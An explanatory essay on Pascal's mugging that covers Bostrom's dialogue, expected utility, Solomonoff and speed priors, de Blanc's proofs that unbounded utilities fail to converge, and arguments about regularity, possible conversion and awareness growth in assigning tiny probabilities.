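# Pascal's Mugging: Can Enormous Stakes Force a Prior or an Action?

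## What is Pascal's mugging?

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose under uncertainty. A stranger asks for a small sum of money and, without evidence, makes a threat or promise so enormous that even a tiny chance of its being true seems to outweigh the sum. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, named the problem in his 2007 blog post *Pascal's Mugging*. In that version, the stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if you refuse. He means that our world is a computer simulation and that whoever runs it is helping him.

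The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of threes 7,625,597,484,987 layers tall, with each three the exponent of the one below. Writing out its digits would take far more material than the known universe contains, and the mugger's number, 3^^^^3, is larger still because it has one more arrow.

Hardly anyone would pay. But you can't be certain that the stranger is lying, and to get the expected number of lives at stake, you multiply the chance that the stranger is telling the truth by 3^^^^3. Yudkowsky imagines a probability written as a decimal point, then a string of zeros as long as the Bible, then a 1. Even with a probability that small, the expected number of lives is still, near enough, 3^^^^3, which far outweighs five dollars.

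The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, replaced the threat with a promise and used manageable numbers. In his dialogue, a mugger stops Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, in a dark alley but finds that he has forgotten his gun. He asks for Pascal's wallet anyway and promises to return double its contents the next day. Pascal declines, and declines again at ten times the contents. He allows that there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will keep his word, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents. Pascal reasonably replies that his estimate was for getting back 100 livres, ten times the 10 livres in his wallet. He thinks the chance of getting 20,000 livres is much lower, because he doubts that the mugger has that much money.

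So the mugger changes the currency. He is, he says, an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, and he can grant any finite quantity of happy life. Pascal puts the probability of such powers at one in a quadrillion. The mugger then asks how likely it is that he has the powers and will also use them to deliver on any promise he might make that night, however extravagant. One in 10 quadrillion, says Pascal, or 10⁻¹⁶. Only now does the mugger name his price. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, which the two of them agree to call 1 unit of value. A promise of 10 quadrillion days would make the deal exactly fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, or 10¹⁸:

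10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100

Pascal would give up 1 unit for an expected 100. He finds no flaw in the mathematics, and he hands over the wallet.

The order of the questions matters because Pascal had earlier defended himself by lowering his estimate as the offer rose, and he gave up that defence when he named a single probability for every promise. In Jeffrey Sanford Russell's sequel to the dialogue, *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him of a gang that uses this method. Its members ask their victim for a probability *p* and then promise a number of happy days *u* large enough that *p* × *u* exceeds the value of the wallet. Had Pascal said 10⁻²⁰, an offer of 10²² days would have brought the product back to 100. Arnauld expects Pascal to lose his wallet again the next day, and Pascal is delighted to hear it.

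The mugger may not even have to speak. In their survey of Pascalian decision theory, *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Alan Hájek and Elizabeth Jackson ask the reader to pick a random person in a stadium crowd. There is some probability that this person would repay a gift of your wallet with an astronomical reward. If the possible reward is large enough, the same expected-value calculation favours giving them the wallet, and then doing the same with the next person.

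### The reasoning Pascal accepts

Pascal loses his wallet by following a theory that most decision theorists regard as the standard account of rational choice. The theory's first component is utility, a number for how good an outcome is to the agent. In the reference page *utility function*, an agent assigns 8 to eating chocolate ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 0 to none. Bostrom's Pascal assigns 1 to a happy day, 2 to two happy days, and so on without limit. His utility is therefore unbounded, which means that for any number, some possible outcome has a higher utility for him.

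Expected utility extends these scores to gambles by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. According to expected utility theory, a rational agent always takes the option with the highest total. For the ice-cream eater, an even chance of chocolate or nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4, so the agent should prefer a certain vanilla, which is worth 5. If the chance of chocolate rises to 70 percent, the gamble is worth 5.6 and the agent should take it instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains that one can defend the theory by defending this formula directly, or by defending a handful of axioms about preference that imply it. Anyone who rejects the formula to refuse the mugger must therefore also reject at least one of the axioms.

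The probabilities in the sum are the agent's credences, or degrees of belief, expressed as numbers from 0 to 1. If you are 80 percent confident of rain tomorrow, your credence in rain is 0.8. On a common account of how belief should guide action, you should then be willing to pay up to $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. Pascal's 10⁻¹⁶ is also a credence, since there are no statistics on Operators of the Seventh Dimension that he could have taken it from.

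Bayes' rule is the usual account of how credences should change with evidence. You start with a prior, the credences you hold before taking the evidence into account, and multiply the odds on a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose one in a hundred coins in a drawer has two heads and the rest are fair. You draw a coin at random, flip it three times, and get three heads. This is certain with a two-headed coin and has a one in eight chance with a fair coin, so the likelihood ratio is 8. The prior odds of 1 to 99 become 8 to 99, and your credence that the coin is two-headed rises from 1 percent to about 7.5 percent.

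The same rule applies to the mugger's claim. Bostrom's mugger points to his pale face, dark eyes and black clothes as telltale signs of an Operator, and he argues that his bare word must count at least slightly in his favour. He may be right, but if all of this were ten times as likely to come from a real Operator as from an ordinary thief, it would only raise Pascal's probability that he is an Operator from 10⁻¹⁷ to about 10⁻¹⁶. With evidence this weak, the result depends almost entirely on the prior and on how fast it shrinks as the mugger promises more.

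This is also why the puzzle worried Yudkowsky, who was thinking about how to build an AI. He had in mind one that assigned its priors by a version of Solomonoff induction, a formal method that favours hypotheses a short computer program can express, and then multiplied each probability by the stakes. A person would dismiss the mugger as a philosopher after easy money and plan for the world as it probably is. The AI would have no such instinct unless its designers had built it in, because it does not read over its own code and discard the parts that seem unreasonable. Unless the tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes happened to cancel exactly, the small differences between them would determine everything the AI did, and the fate of the Earth would be negligible in comparison.

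Yudkowsky left open whether the laugh was a mistake, and asked what standard people might be using when they judge that the formula has gone wrong. He would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay the five dollars, but he could not state the rule behind that refusal. He had found no satisfactory answer since discussing a variant with colleagues in 2006, and he invited philosophers to try.

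### Two older puzzles

The mugging is named after Pascal's Wager, the argument in the *Pensées* that one ought to believe in God, or at least take steps towards believing, because belief is the best bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* sets out the reasoning in modern form. If God exists, wagering for God brings an infinite reward, and every other outcome has some finite value. Any positive credence multiplied by infinity is infinity, so wagering for God has infinite expected utility however unlikely God may be, while wagering against God has only finite expected utility. Much of the criticism targets the infinite reward. For example, tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God also has infinite expected utility, since half of infinity is still infinity, so the argument gives no reason to prefer wagering outright. This objection does not apply to the mugger,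 who assures Pascal that his powers are finite. Handing over the wallet has an expected surplus of 99 units and tossing a coin over it has 49.5, so handing it over outright is better. Pascal's credence also still matters, because if he halves it, the mugger has to double his offer. Hájek and Jackson observe, however, that the Wager could also work with a finite heaven, so the two arguments are more alike than this contrast suggests. The Wager's potential audience is finite, so there is a lowest probability among those who give God any probability at all, and a large enough finite reward will make up for even that.

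The second related problem is the St. Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli devised in 1713 and later writers simplified. You flip a fair coin until it first lands heads, and if that happens on flip *n*, you win 2ⁿ dollars. You have a one-half chance of $2, a quarter chance of $4, an eighth chance of $8, and so on. Each of these infinitely many possibilities adds $1 to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite, and someone who maximized expected money would pay any finite fee to play. Yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* notes, the chance of winning no more than $4 is three quarters. As in the mugging, every prize is finite but there is no upper limit on the prizes. Unlike in the mugging, the coin fixes the probabilities in advance, so you don't have to decide how much to trust a stranger. The St. Petersburg problem also depends on adding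 up an infinite series, whereas Bostrom's mugger needs only one large prize, with a finite expectation of 100, and a credence that Pascal has more or less made up on the spot. The two problems can be combined. Hájek and Michael Smithson have pointed out that if you have any positive credence that someone is really offering you the St. Petersburg game, with prizes paid in utility, your expectation is already infinite, so a mugger who promised Pascal that game would not need to ask him for a specific credence.

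### What the mugger might force

The claim that the mugger's argument "forces" Pascal's hand can mean different things, and a reply to one version may not answer the others.

The mugger might force Pascal to accept a probability. He gets Pascal to concede that the story is possible, treats that concession as a probability above zero, and keeps the probability fixed while increasing the promised reward. Each step can be challenged. Perhaps a claim can be too wild or too poorly specified to warrant any probability, or perhaps its probability should fall at least as fast as the stakes rise, as Pascal's did when the offer went from 100 livres to 20,000.

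The mugger might instead force a choice among priors. Bayes' rule determines how to revise a prior, but not which one to start with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a researcher who has seen a hundred ravens, all of them black. Some internally consistent priors will make her more confident that the next raven is black, and others will make her less so. Subjective Bayesians hold that any consistent prior is permissible, while objective Bayesians add further requirements, such as spreading credence evenly where there is no reason to do otherwise. If several priors remain permissible, someone could argue for the one that assigns the highest probability to the mugger being honest, because so much would be at stake if he were. This would be a practical reason for holding a belief, like the one Pascal offered in the Wager, where he sought to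 show that we should believe in God rather than that God exists.

The mugger might instead force an action. In Bostrom's story, Pascal's credence in the mugger's claim is still 10⁻¹⁶ when he hands over his wallet. He does it because he follows the rule of maximizing expected utility. Spending an hour looking into the claim before dismissing it is a smaller sacrifice and may be harder to refuse. If a 10⁻¹⁶ chance at 10¹⁸ happy days is worth a wallet, it seems worth an hour of checking too, and many other strangers have claims to check.

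This report examines the probability, then the choice of prior, then the action, and finally which decision rules let someone refuse the mugger and what drawbacks those rules have. Fanaticism is the view that no probability is too small for a sufficiently large prize to outweigh a sure good. It seems absurd to many people, but Hájek and Jackson leave open the possibility that rejecting it is worse.

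## Why can the stakes grow faster than the probability shrinks?

The stakes can grow faster than the probability shrinks under the prior Yudkowsky had in mind, which is based on the length of a hypothesis's description, because a slightly longer description can name a vastly larger number. Under a different prior, the probability can shrink fast enough to keep the product of probability and stakes small. Pascal assumed that it would when the mugger's offer rose from 100 livres to 20,000.

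### Measuring a hypothesis by its shortest program

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer simpler explanations. To use it in a calculation, you need a numerical measure of simplicity. One candidate is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. For example, a one-line program can print "01" repeated 500,000 times, which is a string of a million digits. But if a string of the same length records a million coin flips, almost certainly no program much shorter than the string itself will reproduce it.

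In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff built a prior on this idea. Each hypothesis is a program that generates observations, and its weight is about 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. This is the chance of producing the program by flipping a coin for each bit, so a 10-bit program has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and each additional bit halves the weight. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an idealized agent that uses the same weights.

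Changing the programming language changes program length by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Jan Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) sets out the main theoretical result in the prior's favor. If a computable process generates the data, someone who predicts with Solomonoff's method will not make many more errors, on average, than someone who knew the process from the start. In the long run this holds even for a terrible choice of language. Nobody can calculate the prior exactly, because no general procedure can determine which programs will ever finish running, but it is a serious candidate for an ideal of learning from evidence.

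### Short programs for enormous numbers

Each extra arrow in the mugger's number repeats the operation before it, so 3^^^3 is 3^^(3^^3), an enormous tower of threes. A tower of just four threes, 3^^4, is 3 to the power of 7,625,597,484,987, which has about 3.6 trillion digits.

A program that computes these numbers consists of little more than the rule that *n* arrows repeat the operation with *n* − 1 arrows. In Python, it fits into fewer than 100 characters, or 800 bits. The number 2⁸⁰⁰ has 241 digits, and 3^^4 is already far larger. Going from 3^^^3 to 3^^^^3 changes only one digit in the program, the number of arrows, so the program stays the same length.

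The mugger's story involves more than a number. *Pascal's Mugging* acknowledges that "magic powers from outside the Matrix" are much more complex than the English words suggest, because a program would have to spell out the outer world, its computer and the mugger's connection to it. If all of this takes a billion bits, the prior probability has about 300 million zeros after the decimal point. Multiplying that probability by 3^^4 still gives a number with about 3.6 trillion digits.

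A game called the busy beaver shows how little description an enormous number needs. Players look for the Turing machine, a very simple idealized computer, that runs longest before halting among all those with a given number of rules. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) gives the answers for one to five rules as 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870 steps. Nobody knows the answer for six rules, but in June 2025 a contributor known as mxdys found a machine that runs for more than 2^^^5 steps, which is more than 3^^^3. The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* page lists the machine's twelve instructions, each giving a symbol to write, a direction to move and the next rule to use. Each instruction takes five bits, so 60 bits describe the machine, and 2⁶⁰ is only about 10¹⁸. According to the bbchallenge wiki's *Graham's number* page, a machine with 14 rules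 can run for more steps than Graham's number, which is far larger than 3^^^^3. By the same count, that machine takes 168 bits.

Shawn Ligocki, a software engineer who hunts for these machines, explained how they reach such large numbers in a comment on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's post *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*. A Turing machine can easily add. Repeating addition in a loop gives multiplication, repeating multiplication gives exponentiation, and so on, so each further loop adds roughly one more arrow.

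### De Blanc's proof

So far this concerns a single hypothesis with a huge payoff, but an agent with a Solomonoff prior has infinitely many hypotheses and must add up all their contributions to get an expected utility. An undated draft, *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)*, gives a simple case in which the sum has no finite value. In it, a program first replays every observation you have ever made and then simulates a long, happy human life *m*^^^*m* times. Replaying your past takes a huge but fixed number of bits, *C*, and writing down *m* takes about log₂ *m* more. The hypothesis therefore has a prior of about 2 to the power of minus *C*, divided by *m*. If each happy life adds 1 to your utility, the contributions for *m* = 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 2 and a third of 3^^^3, all multiplied by the same tiny constant. The contributions grow without limit, so multiplying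 them by a fixed constant can't make their sum finite.

Peter de Blanc, who had discussed the puzzle with Yudkowsky in 2006, proved a much more general result in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). He treats the agent's environment as a black box that takes a whole number and returns a whole number. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and knows the output of each.

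He makes three assumptions:

- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far.
- These probabilities have a computable floor. Given a program for a hypothesis, one can calculate a positive number that its probability is sure to equal or exceed. The Solomonoff prior has such a floor, because a hypothesis's weight depends on its shortest program, and any program for it sets a limit on how long the shortest can be.
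- The agent's utility depends on what the box returns, and for any number, however large, a computer search will find an output whose utility is at least that far from zero.

Let *k* be an input the agent has not tried, and suppose all possible programs are numbered. Let B(*x*) be the largest number that any program up to number *x* returns when given *k*, leaving out the programs that never finish. B is closely related to the busy beaver numbers, which, as *The New Lower Bound on Busy Beaver of 6* (2025) notes, grow faster than any computable function. De Blanc proves by contradiction that B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Suppose B stopped exceeding some computable function after a certain point. Adding a large enough constant to that function, to cover the earlier exceptions, would give a computable function F that is always larger than B. But by a theorem of Stephen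 Kleene's, there is a program that, when given *k*, returns F(*p*), where *p* is the program's own number. B(*p*) must therefore be at least F(*p*), which is a contradiction.

De Blanc then turns each program on the list into a hypothesis about the box. On inputs the agent has tried, the hypothetical box returns the known results. On any other input, it runs the program on *k* to get a number N, searches for an output whose utility is at least N in absolute value, and returns that output. The hypothesis fits all the evidence, and its stakes are at least N.

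A computer can do this conversion, so the floor on each hypothesis's probability is also computable. If the floor is one in a thousand, the utility has to reach 1,000 for the product to reach 1. The required utility is therefore a computable function of the program's place on the list, and B exceeds it infinitely often. This means infinitely many hypotheses contribute at least 1 to the sum, or at most −1. A series converges only if its terms shrink towards zero, and these do not, so the expected utility of trying *k* is undefined. This can't happen with a bounded utility function, because the probabilities add up to 1 and so the sum can't exceed the bound. A computable utility function therefore has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

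A comment on Paul Christiano's post *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* suggests a shorter route to what the commenter believes is the same result. A short program can choose a target utility at random, with the odds of the St. Petersburg game, and then search for an outcome at least that good. A Solomonoff prior gives this program positive probability, so the agent already has some credence that it is playing the St. Petersburg game. That credence is enough for Hájek and Smithson's point about infinite expectations to apply.

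### Why the theory cannot rank the options

The 2007 proof is about a single input to a box. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) asks how an agent that repeatedly acts and observes should choose a policy, a rule that fixes what to do after any history. Utility now depends on the agent's entire infinite sequence of perceptions. If a computer search can find perceptions that guarantee arbitrarily high utility, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If the search can also find perceptions that guarantee arbitrarily low utility, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

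The environments in his proof play out the same way whatever the agent does, so they keep the expected-utility sum from converging for any policy. They also reproduce the agent's past perceptions exactly. By Bayes' rule, observing what a hypothesis predicted with certainty can't lower that hypothesis's probability, so the agent can't solve the problem by making more observations.

The sum still doesn't converge if you ignore the environments in which your choice makes no difference and add up only the differences between paying and refusing. The same construction produces environments where you get a vast utility only if you pay, and others where you get it only if you refuse, so the sum of the differences contains infinitely many terms of 1 or more and infinitely many of −1 or less.

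All of this is true before any mugger speaks. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal gets an expected gain of 100 because he considers only one hypothesis about the mugger's promise. An agent that considered every computable hypothesis, with an unbounded utility function of the kind de Blanc describes, would have no defined expected utility for paying or refusing, so it couldn't use expected utility to choose between them. A machine with limited time could act on the sum over the first million hypotheses on its list, but it might get the opposite answer from the first two million.

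The failure to converge affects every choice, including the one between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. If expected utility theory only told you to pay muggers, you could accept that and lose five dollars now and then, or treat muggings as an exception and go on using the theory elsewhere. The 2015 post *Against Expected Utility* mentions someone who had decided to trust the mathematics over his intuitions about large numbers. The post argues that even this doesn't work, because there is always a less probable hypothesis than the mugger's with a still larger payoff, so the calculation never produces an answer.

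One response is to call all these options infinitely good and leave them tied or unranked. Christiano finds this unsatisfying because an agent with an infinite expectation would then be indifferent to gaining a dollar in every possible world, and even to doubling the probability of every good world. Suppose you face a 1 percent chance of playing the St. Petersburg game with payoffs in utility and a 99 percent chance of a billion years of torture. If all infinite expectations are tied, swapping the two probabilities would be no improvement.

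### Four ways out

De Blanc's 2009 paper ends with four assumptions that one could change. He thinks the simplest change may be to bound the utility function, which guarantees convergence. Wyeth and Hutter in effect do this by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means that a long enough beginning of a history fixes its utility as closely as you like. They want their agent to accept as wide a class of utility functions as possible, but they require continuity to guarantee that a best policy exists. Their agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, so every continuous utility function has a maximum. These results don't settle whether it is reasonable for one's values to be bounded.

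Another option is to let utility depend on something other than the agent's perceptions. De Blanc calls the perception assumption perhaps the most philosophically questionable in his paper, since it is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of family and friends rather than the family and friends themselves. Without this assumption, his proof no longer applies, and whether the sum converges depends on what the agent values. The draft with the *m*^^^*m* happy lives shows that it can still diverge for someone who cares about the lives themselves, whether or not anyone perceives them.

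The utility function could also be uncomputable. De Blanc's example is an agent that values a sequence of perceptions by its Kolmogorov complexity. This utility has no upper limit, yet he finds that its expected value is finite. In his paper's sample prior, the weight of the *i*-th program is proportional to 2⁻ⁱ, while the complexity of what it generates grows only about as fast as the logarithm of *i*, so the contributions soon become negligible. It is hard to see who would want this utility function, though. Being uncomputable is also not enough to escape the theorem, which still applies whenever a computer can find outcomes that are guaranteed to be better than any given level. It therefore probably applies to someone who values happy lives without limit and could recognize a description of a world with a million of them, or with 3^^^3.

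The remaining option is to consider fewer hypotheses. De Blanc suggests that perhaps not all computable environments deserve consideration, but he doesn't say which to leave out. Any restriction would have to exclude the hypotheses that cause the problem, and it would need a justification beyond solving the problem.

### Penalizing time and memory

A gentler approach is to keep all the programs but give less weight to those that need a lot of computation. Yudkowsky raised this idea in his original post, and Jürgen Schmidhuber had already worked out a version of it, the speed prior, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. As *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) explains, the speed prior penalizes both the length of a program and its running time. For a program of a given length, doubling the running time halves the weight. (The leverage penalty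 is a different proposal, which lowers a hypothesis's prior according to how many people it says you can affect.)

This works against Yudkowsky's mugger. Suppose that simulating a person takes at least one step of computation. A program that simulates 3^^^^3 people then needs at least 3^^^^3 steps, and its weight is smaller than 1 divided by that number. It therefore adds less than one to the expected number of lives, and longer programs add less. The contributions of all programs sum to a finite total. De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply because this prior has no computable floor, since you can't in general work out from a program's text how long it will run.

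But this protection only works if value takes computation to produce. It would not protect an agent whose utility was whatever number appeared on a screen, because a program can print the six characters "3^^^^3" almost instantly.

The speed prior is also a reasonable way to learn about some kinds of world. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved that a variant of it can predict data from any random process whose probabilities a computer can estimate in polynomial time, which means roughly that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the amount of data. They also showed that Schmidhuber's original version can predict non-random sequences that are computable in polynomial time, but left open whether it can do the same for random processes.

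Yudkowsky objects that the penalty is a hack. It solves the problem, but he sees no reason to think that explanations which take more computing are less likely to be true. A rough simulation of your mind would take exponentially less computing than real quantum physics, so under the penalty you would have to conclude that you are probably living in one. You would also have to suspect that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since a program for the backdrop would need less memory. If computing a hundred billion real galaxies takes a hundred billion times as long as computing the backdrop, the speed prior makes the real ones a hundred billion times less likely, unless the backdrop needs a longer program. Both programs could predict exactly the same night sky, in which case no telescope observation could correct the odds.

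## Must every conceivable claim be given some probability?

The simplest way to refuse the mugger is to give his claim a probability of zero. Zero times any number of lives is zero, so adding more arrows to his number wouldn't change the result. The Solomonoff prior doesn't allow this, because it gives some weight to every hypothesis that a program can express, but nobody has to use that prior. There are more general arguments against assigning zero, and some of them also seem to set a minimum probability above zero.

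### The case against zero

Many philosophers accept regularity, the principle that a rational person gives zero credence only to impossibilities. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, counts a claim as possible for you if you aren't certain that it is false. By that standard, the mugger's claim is possible for nearly everyone.

The best-known argument for regularity is that no evidence can raise a credence of zero, because Bayes' rule only multiplies the odds you start with. The philosopher David Lewis complained in 1980 that someone with such a credence "would stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence". Another argument is about betting. If you have zero credence that the mugger is an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, then $0 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if he is one, so you should be willing to give such tickets away. You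 can't gain anything by doing so, and you lose a dollar on each ticket if he is an Operator.

Easwaran rejects both arguments. He answers the betting argument by denying that credences alone must settle every bet. When a bet's price exactly matches its expected payout, you can still turn it down if you see that it could lose you money but couldn't make you any.

His answer to Lewis starts from cases in which zero is hard to avoid. Suppose a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a board. The vertical line through the exact centre fits inside a strip one thousandth as wide as the board, so the chance of hitting the line is below 1 in 1,000. The same reasoning works for a millionth, a billionth and so on, so no positive real number is small enough to be the probability. Yet the dart could land there. Hájek and Jackson note that a radium atom likewise has zero probability of decaying at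 exactly noon. New evidence can raise such probabilities above zero. If you learn that the dart hit one of two particular points, each of which had zero probability, you can now give each of them one half. This requires a theory of conditional probability that still works when what you learn had zero probability, and Karl Popper and others have supplied such theories.

So a credence of zero can rise, but only when you learn something that also had a credence of zero. This doesn't help someone who gives zero to the mugger's claim. If the mugger opened a portal in the sky, you would be learning something that already had a small positive probability, since you might hallucinate a portal or walk into an elaborate hoax. Your credence in his claim would stay at zero, and Lewis's complaint would be fair.

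Easwaran's examples show that an event with zero credence can still be possible. He suggests that you can rank such an event above an impossible one by comparing your conditional credences, or the possibilities each event includes. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, offers a counterexample to this and similar proposals, although he agrees that they put possible events above impossible ones.

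Even if regularity is right, it does little to help the mugger. Your credence in his story has to be above zero, but it can be as small as you like. If you give the story a probability of 1 divided by the square of 3^^^^3, you satisfy regularity, and the expected number of lives at stake is 1 divided by 3^^^^3.

### What it would take to convince you

Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody's credence is really that small. In his version, the mugger wants five dollars to save 10^10^10^10 lives in another dimension. This number is far smaller than Yudkowsky's, but it is still a 1 followed by 10^10^10 zeros. To give the story a probability of 1 in 10^10^10^10, you would have to be almost unimaginably sure that your reasoning contained no mistake. He points out that if you made one bet with that much confidence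 every second until the end of the universe, you would make only about 10^10^10 bets, and you might well lose at least one.

In his main argument, he asks what would change your mind. Just after the mugger asks for the money, a giant hole appears in the sky and an alien comes out of it, yelling "You can't run forever!" The mugger makes a sign with his hands, a portal opens, and he pulls you through. You spend the next few days having adventures with him as he tries to save the lives, as he said he would. Would you end up believing him?

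The argument from possible conversion is that if some evidence would convince you of a claim, Bayes' rule sets a minimum for your prior odds. To reach even odds or better after evidence with a likelihood ratio of L, you must have started at odds of at least 1 to L. Suppose you would believe the mugger after seeing evidence a million times more probable if he is honest than if he isn't. Your prior odds must then have been at least 1 to a million. Had they been 1 to a trillion, the same evidence would have raised them only to 1 to a million, and you would still think he was lying.

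The likelihood ratio can't be arbitrarily high, because you might be hallucinating. Suppose you have a one in a million chance of a hallucination lasting several days, and a one in a thousand chance that such a hallucination would match this adventure. You then have at least a one in a billion chance of having the experience even if the mugger is lying, so the likelihood ratio is at most about a billion. With a prior of one in a billion, you would come home thinking the mugger's story and a hallucination about equally likely. With the prior of 10⁻¹⁶ that Bostrom's Pascal settled on, you would think a hallucination ten million times more likely. Further adventures might not help much, since you could presumably be hallucinating those too.

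These numbers are guesses, so Kokotajlo uses a rival explanation that is easier to quantify and even less probable. A Boltzmann brain is a brain that particles form by chance in empty space, with false memories. He puts the chance of one forming in exactly your present state at about 1 in *e* to the power of 10⁶⁶, and the chance of its then experiencing this adventure at about 1 in 2 to the power of 10¹². The product is a decimal with about 4 × 10⁶⁵ zeros after the point. If you would sooner believe the mugger than believe you are a Boltzmann brain, your prior for his story was higher than this product. Multiplying 10^10^10^10 lives by the product removes only about 4 × 10⁶⁵ of the number's 10^10^10 zeros, which makes almost no difference.

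Yudkowsky had told an earlier version of the story in *Pascal's Muggle*, a follow-up to his original post. There the mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰), and the listener gives this a prior of one in a googolplex. When the mugger tears open the sky, the listener replies that no experience could be strong enough evidence, because the chance of his neurons rearranging themselves at random to fake it would always be higher than one in a googolplex. He is willing to believe the man is a Matrix Lord, but he remains absolutely certain that the man won't save a googolplex of people.

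### Hypotheses you had never considered

The argument from possible conversion assumes that you already had a prior for the mugger's claim. But Pascal had presumably never thought about Operators of the Seventh Dimension before the mugger claimed to be one, so he had no credence in them, which is different from having a credence of zero. Philosophers call coming to consider a new possibility "awareness growth" and distinguish it from learning evidence about an old one.

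Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, illustrates the difference between ruling out a possibility and becoming aware of a new one with a friend called Jan. You think the probability that she is a liberal is 3/12, a centrist 2/12 and a conservative 7/12. If you learn that she isn't a conservative, Bayes' rule gives you 3/5 for liberal and 2/5 for centrist. Suppose you instead acquire the concept of a leftist, and it occurs to you that Jan might be one. Bayes' rule doesn't determine how probable that is, or which of your other credences to reduce.

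One proposal, reverse Bayesianism, is to keep the ratios between your old credences the same when you think of a new possibility. Anna Mahtani has a counterexample to one version of it. You are staying with your friend Bob, a tenant, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think it is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord, so "Bob" and "a tenant" each have a credence of one half. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. If you keep the old ratios, "Bob" must stay exactly as probable as "a tenant", so you must give zero credence to the singer being another tenant, even though that is an ordinary possibility you just hadn't thought of before.

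Pettigrew looks for a better rule in six standard arguments for updating by Bayes' rule. All six support the same rule for new evidence, but he finds that they support three different rules for awareness growth. Two compare plans for changing your credences by their expected results, and they place no constraint on you here because you can't calculate the expected result of a plan for a possibility you haven't thought of. Another two require your present credences to be a weighted average of the ones you might end up with. This is nearly as weak, since it allows a bizarre response to one new possibility as long as an equally bizarre response to another would have balanced it. The last two place no constraint on you if the new possibility falls outside all the old ones. If it only subdivides an old one, they require you to keep your old credences, which Pettigrew thinks is too strict.

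His explanation is that a prior has authority over you only while you still see the world through it. Learning of a new possibility can end that authority, typically when you realize you would have started with different credences if you had known about it. The effect is usually local, so learning about leftists may unsettle your views on Jan's politics but not your estimate of how many white rhinos are left. A sceptical hypothesis, such as Descartes' demon, can unsettle all your views. He concludes that rationality constrains our response to new possibilities much less than it constrains our response to evidence.

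The mugger supplies a new possibility and some weak evidence for it, namely his word. If Pettigrew is right, rationality probably didn't require Pascal to start at one in a quadrillion rather than at 10⁻⁴⁰. It doesn't clearly favour zero either. Suppose you are unsure about Jan's politics, and you put a third of your credence on each of liberal, centrist and conservative, leaving nothing for leftist. You will then pay £1 for each of three tickets, each worth £3 if its label is correct. You break even if Jan is one of the three, and you lose £3 if she is a leftist. Pettigrew thinks that noticing this should prompt you to change your credences, though you could also give Easwaran's answer and decline the bets.

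Awareness growth also suggests a way around the argument from possible conversion. Pettigrew allows that evidence, like a new idea, can sometimes shock people into abandoning their priors. You might give the mugger's story a probability too small for any evidence to overcome, see the portal, abandon your prior and choose a new one. You would then believe him without ever having had the prior that Kokotajlo infers. (An updateless agent, which keeps to the policy its original prior rates best, could not do this.) But Kokotajlo has already told you about the portal, so seeing it would no longer surprise you. And if you plan to abandon Bayes' rule when you see it, someone could offer you bets, some now and some later, that you would accept and that together would be certain to lose you money.

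### Infinitesimal, imprecise and missing credences

Perhaps a credence doesn't have to be an ordinary number. Lewis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed infinitesimal credences to save regularity in cases like the dart. An infinitesimal is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Infinitesimal credences seem ideal for refusing the mugger, because an infinitesimal times any finite number is still infinitesimal. An infinitesimal chance of saving a finite number of lives, however large, would not be worth five dollars.

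Easwaran shows, however, that an infinitesimal credence is as hard to raise to an ordinary level as a credence of zero. When you learn something, you divide by the probability it had, and an infinitesimal divided by an ordinary positive number is still infinitesimal. Only evidence that was infinitesimally probable could make you believe the mugger, and the portal was more probable than that.

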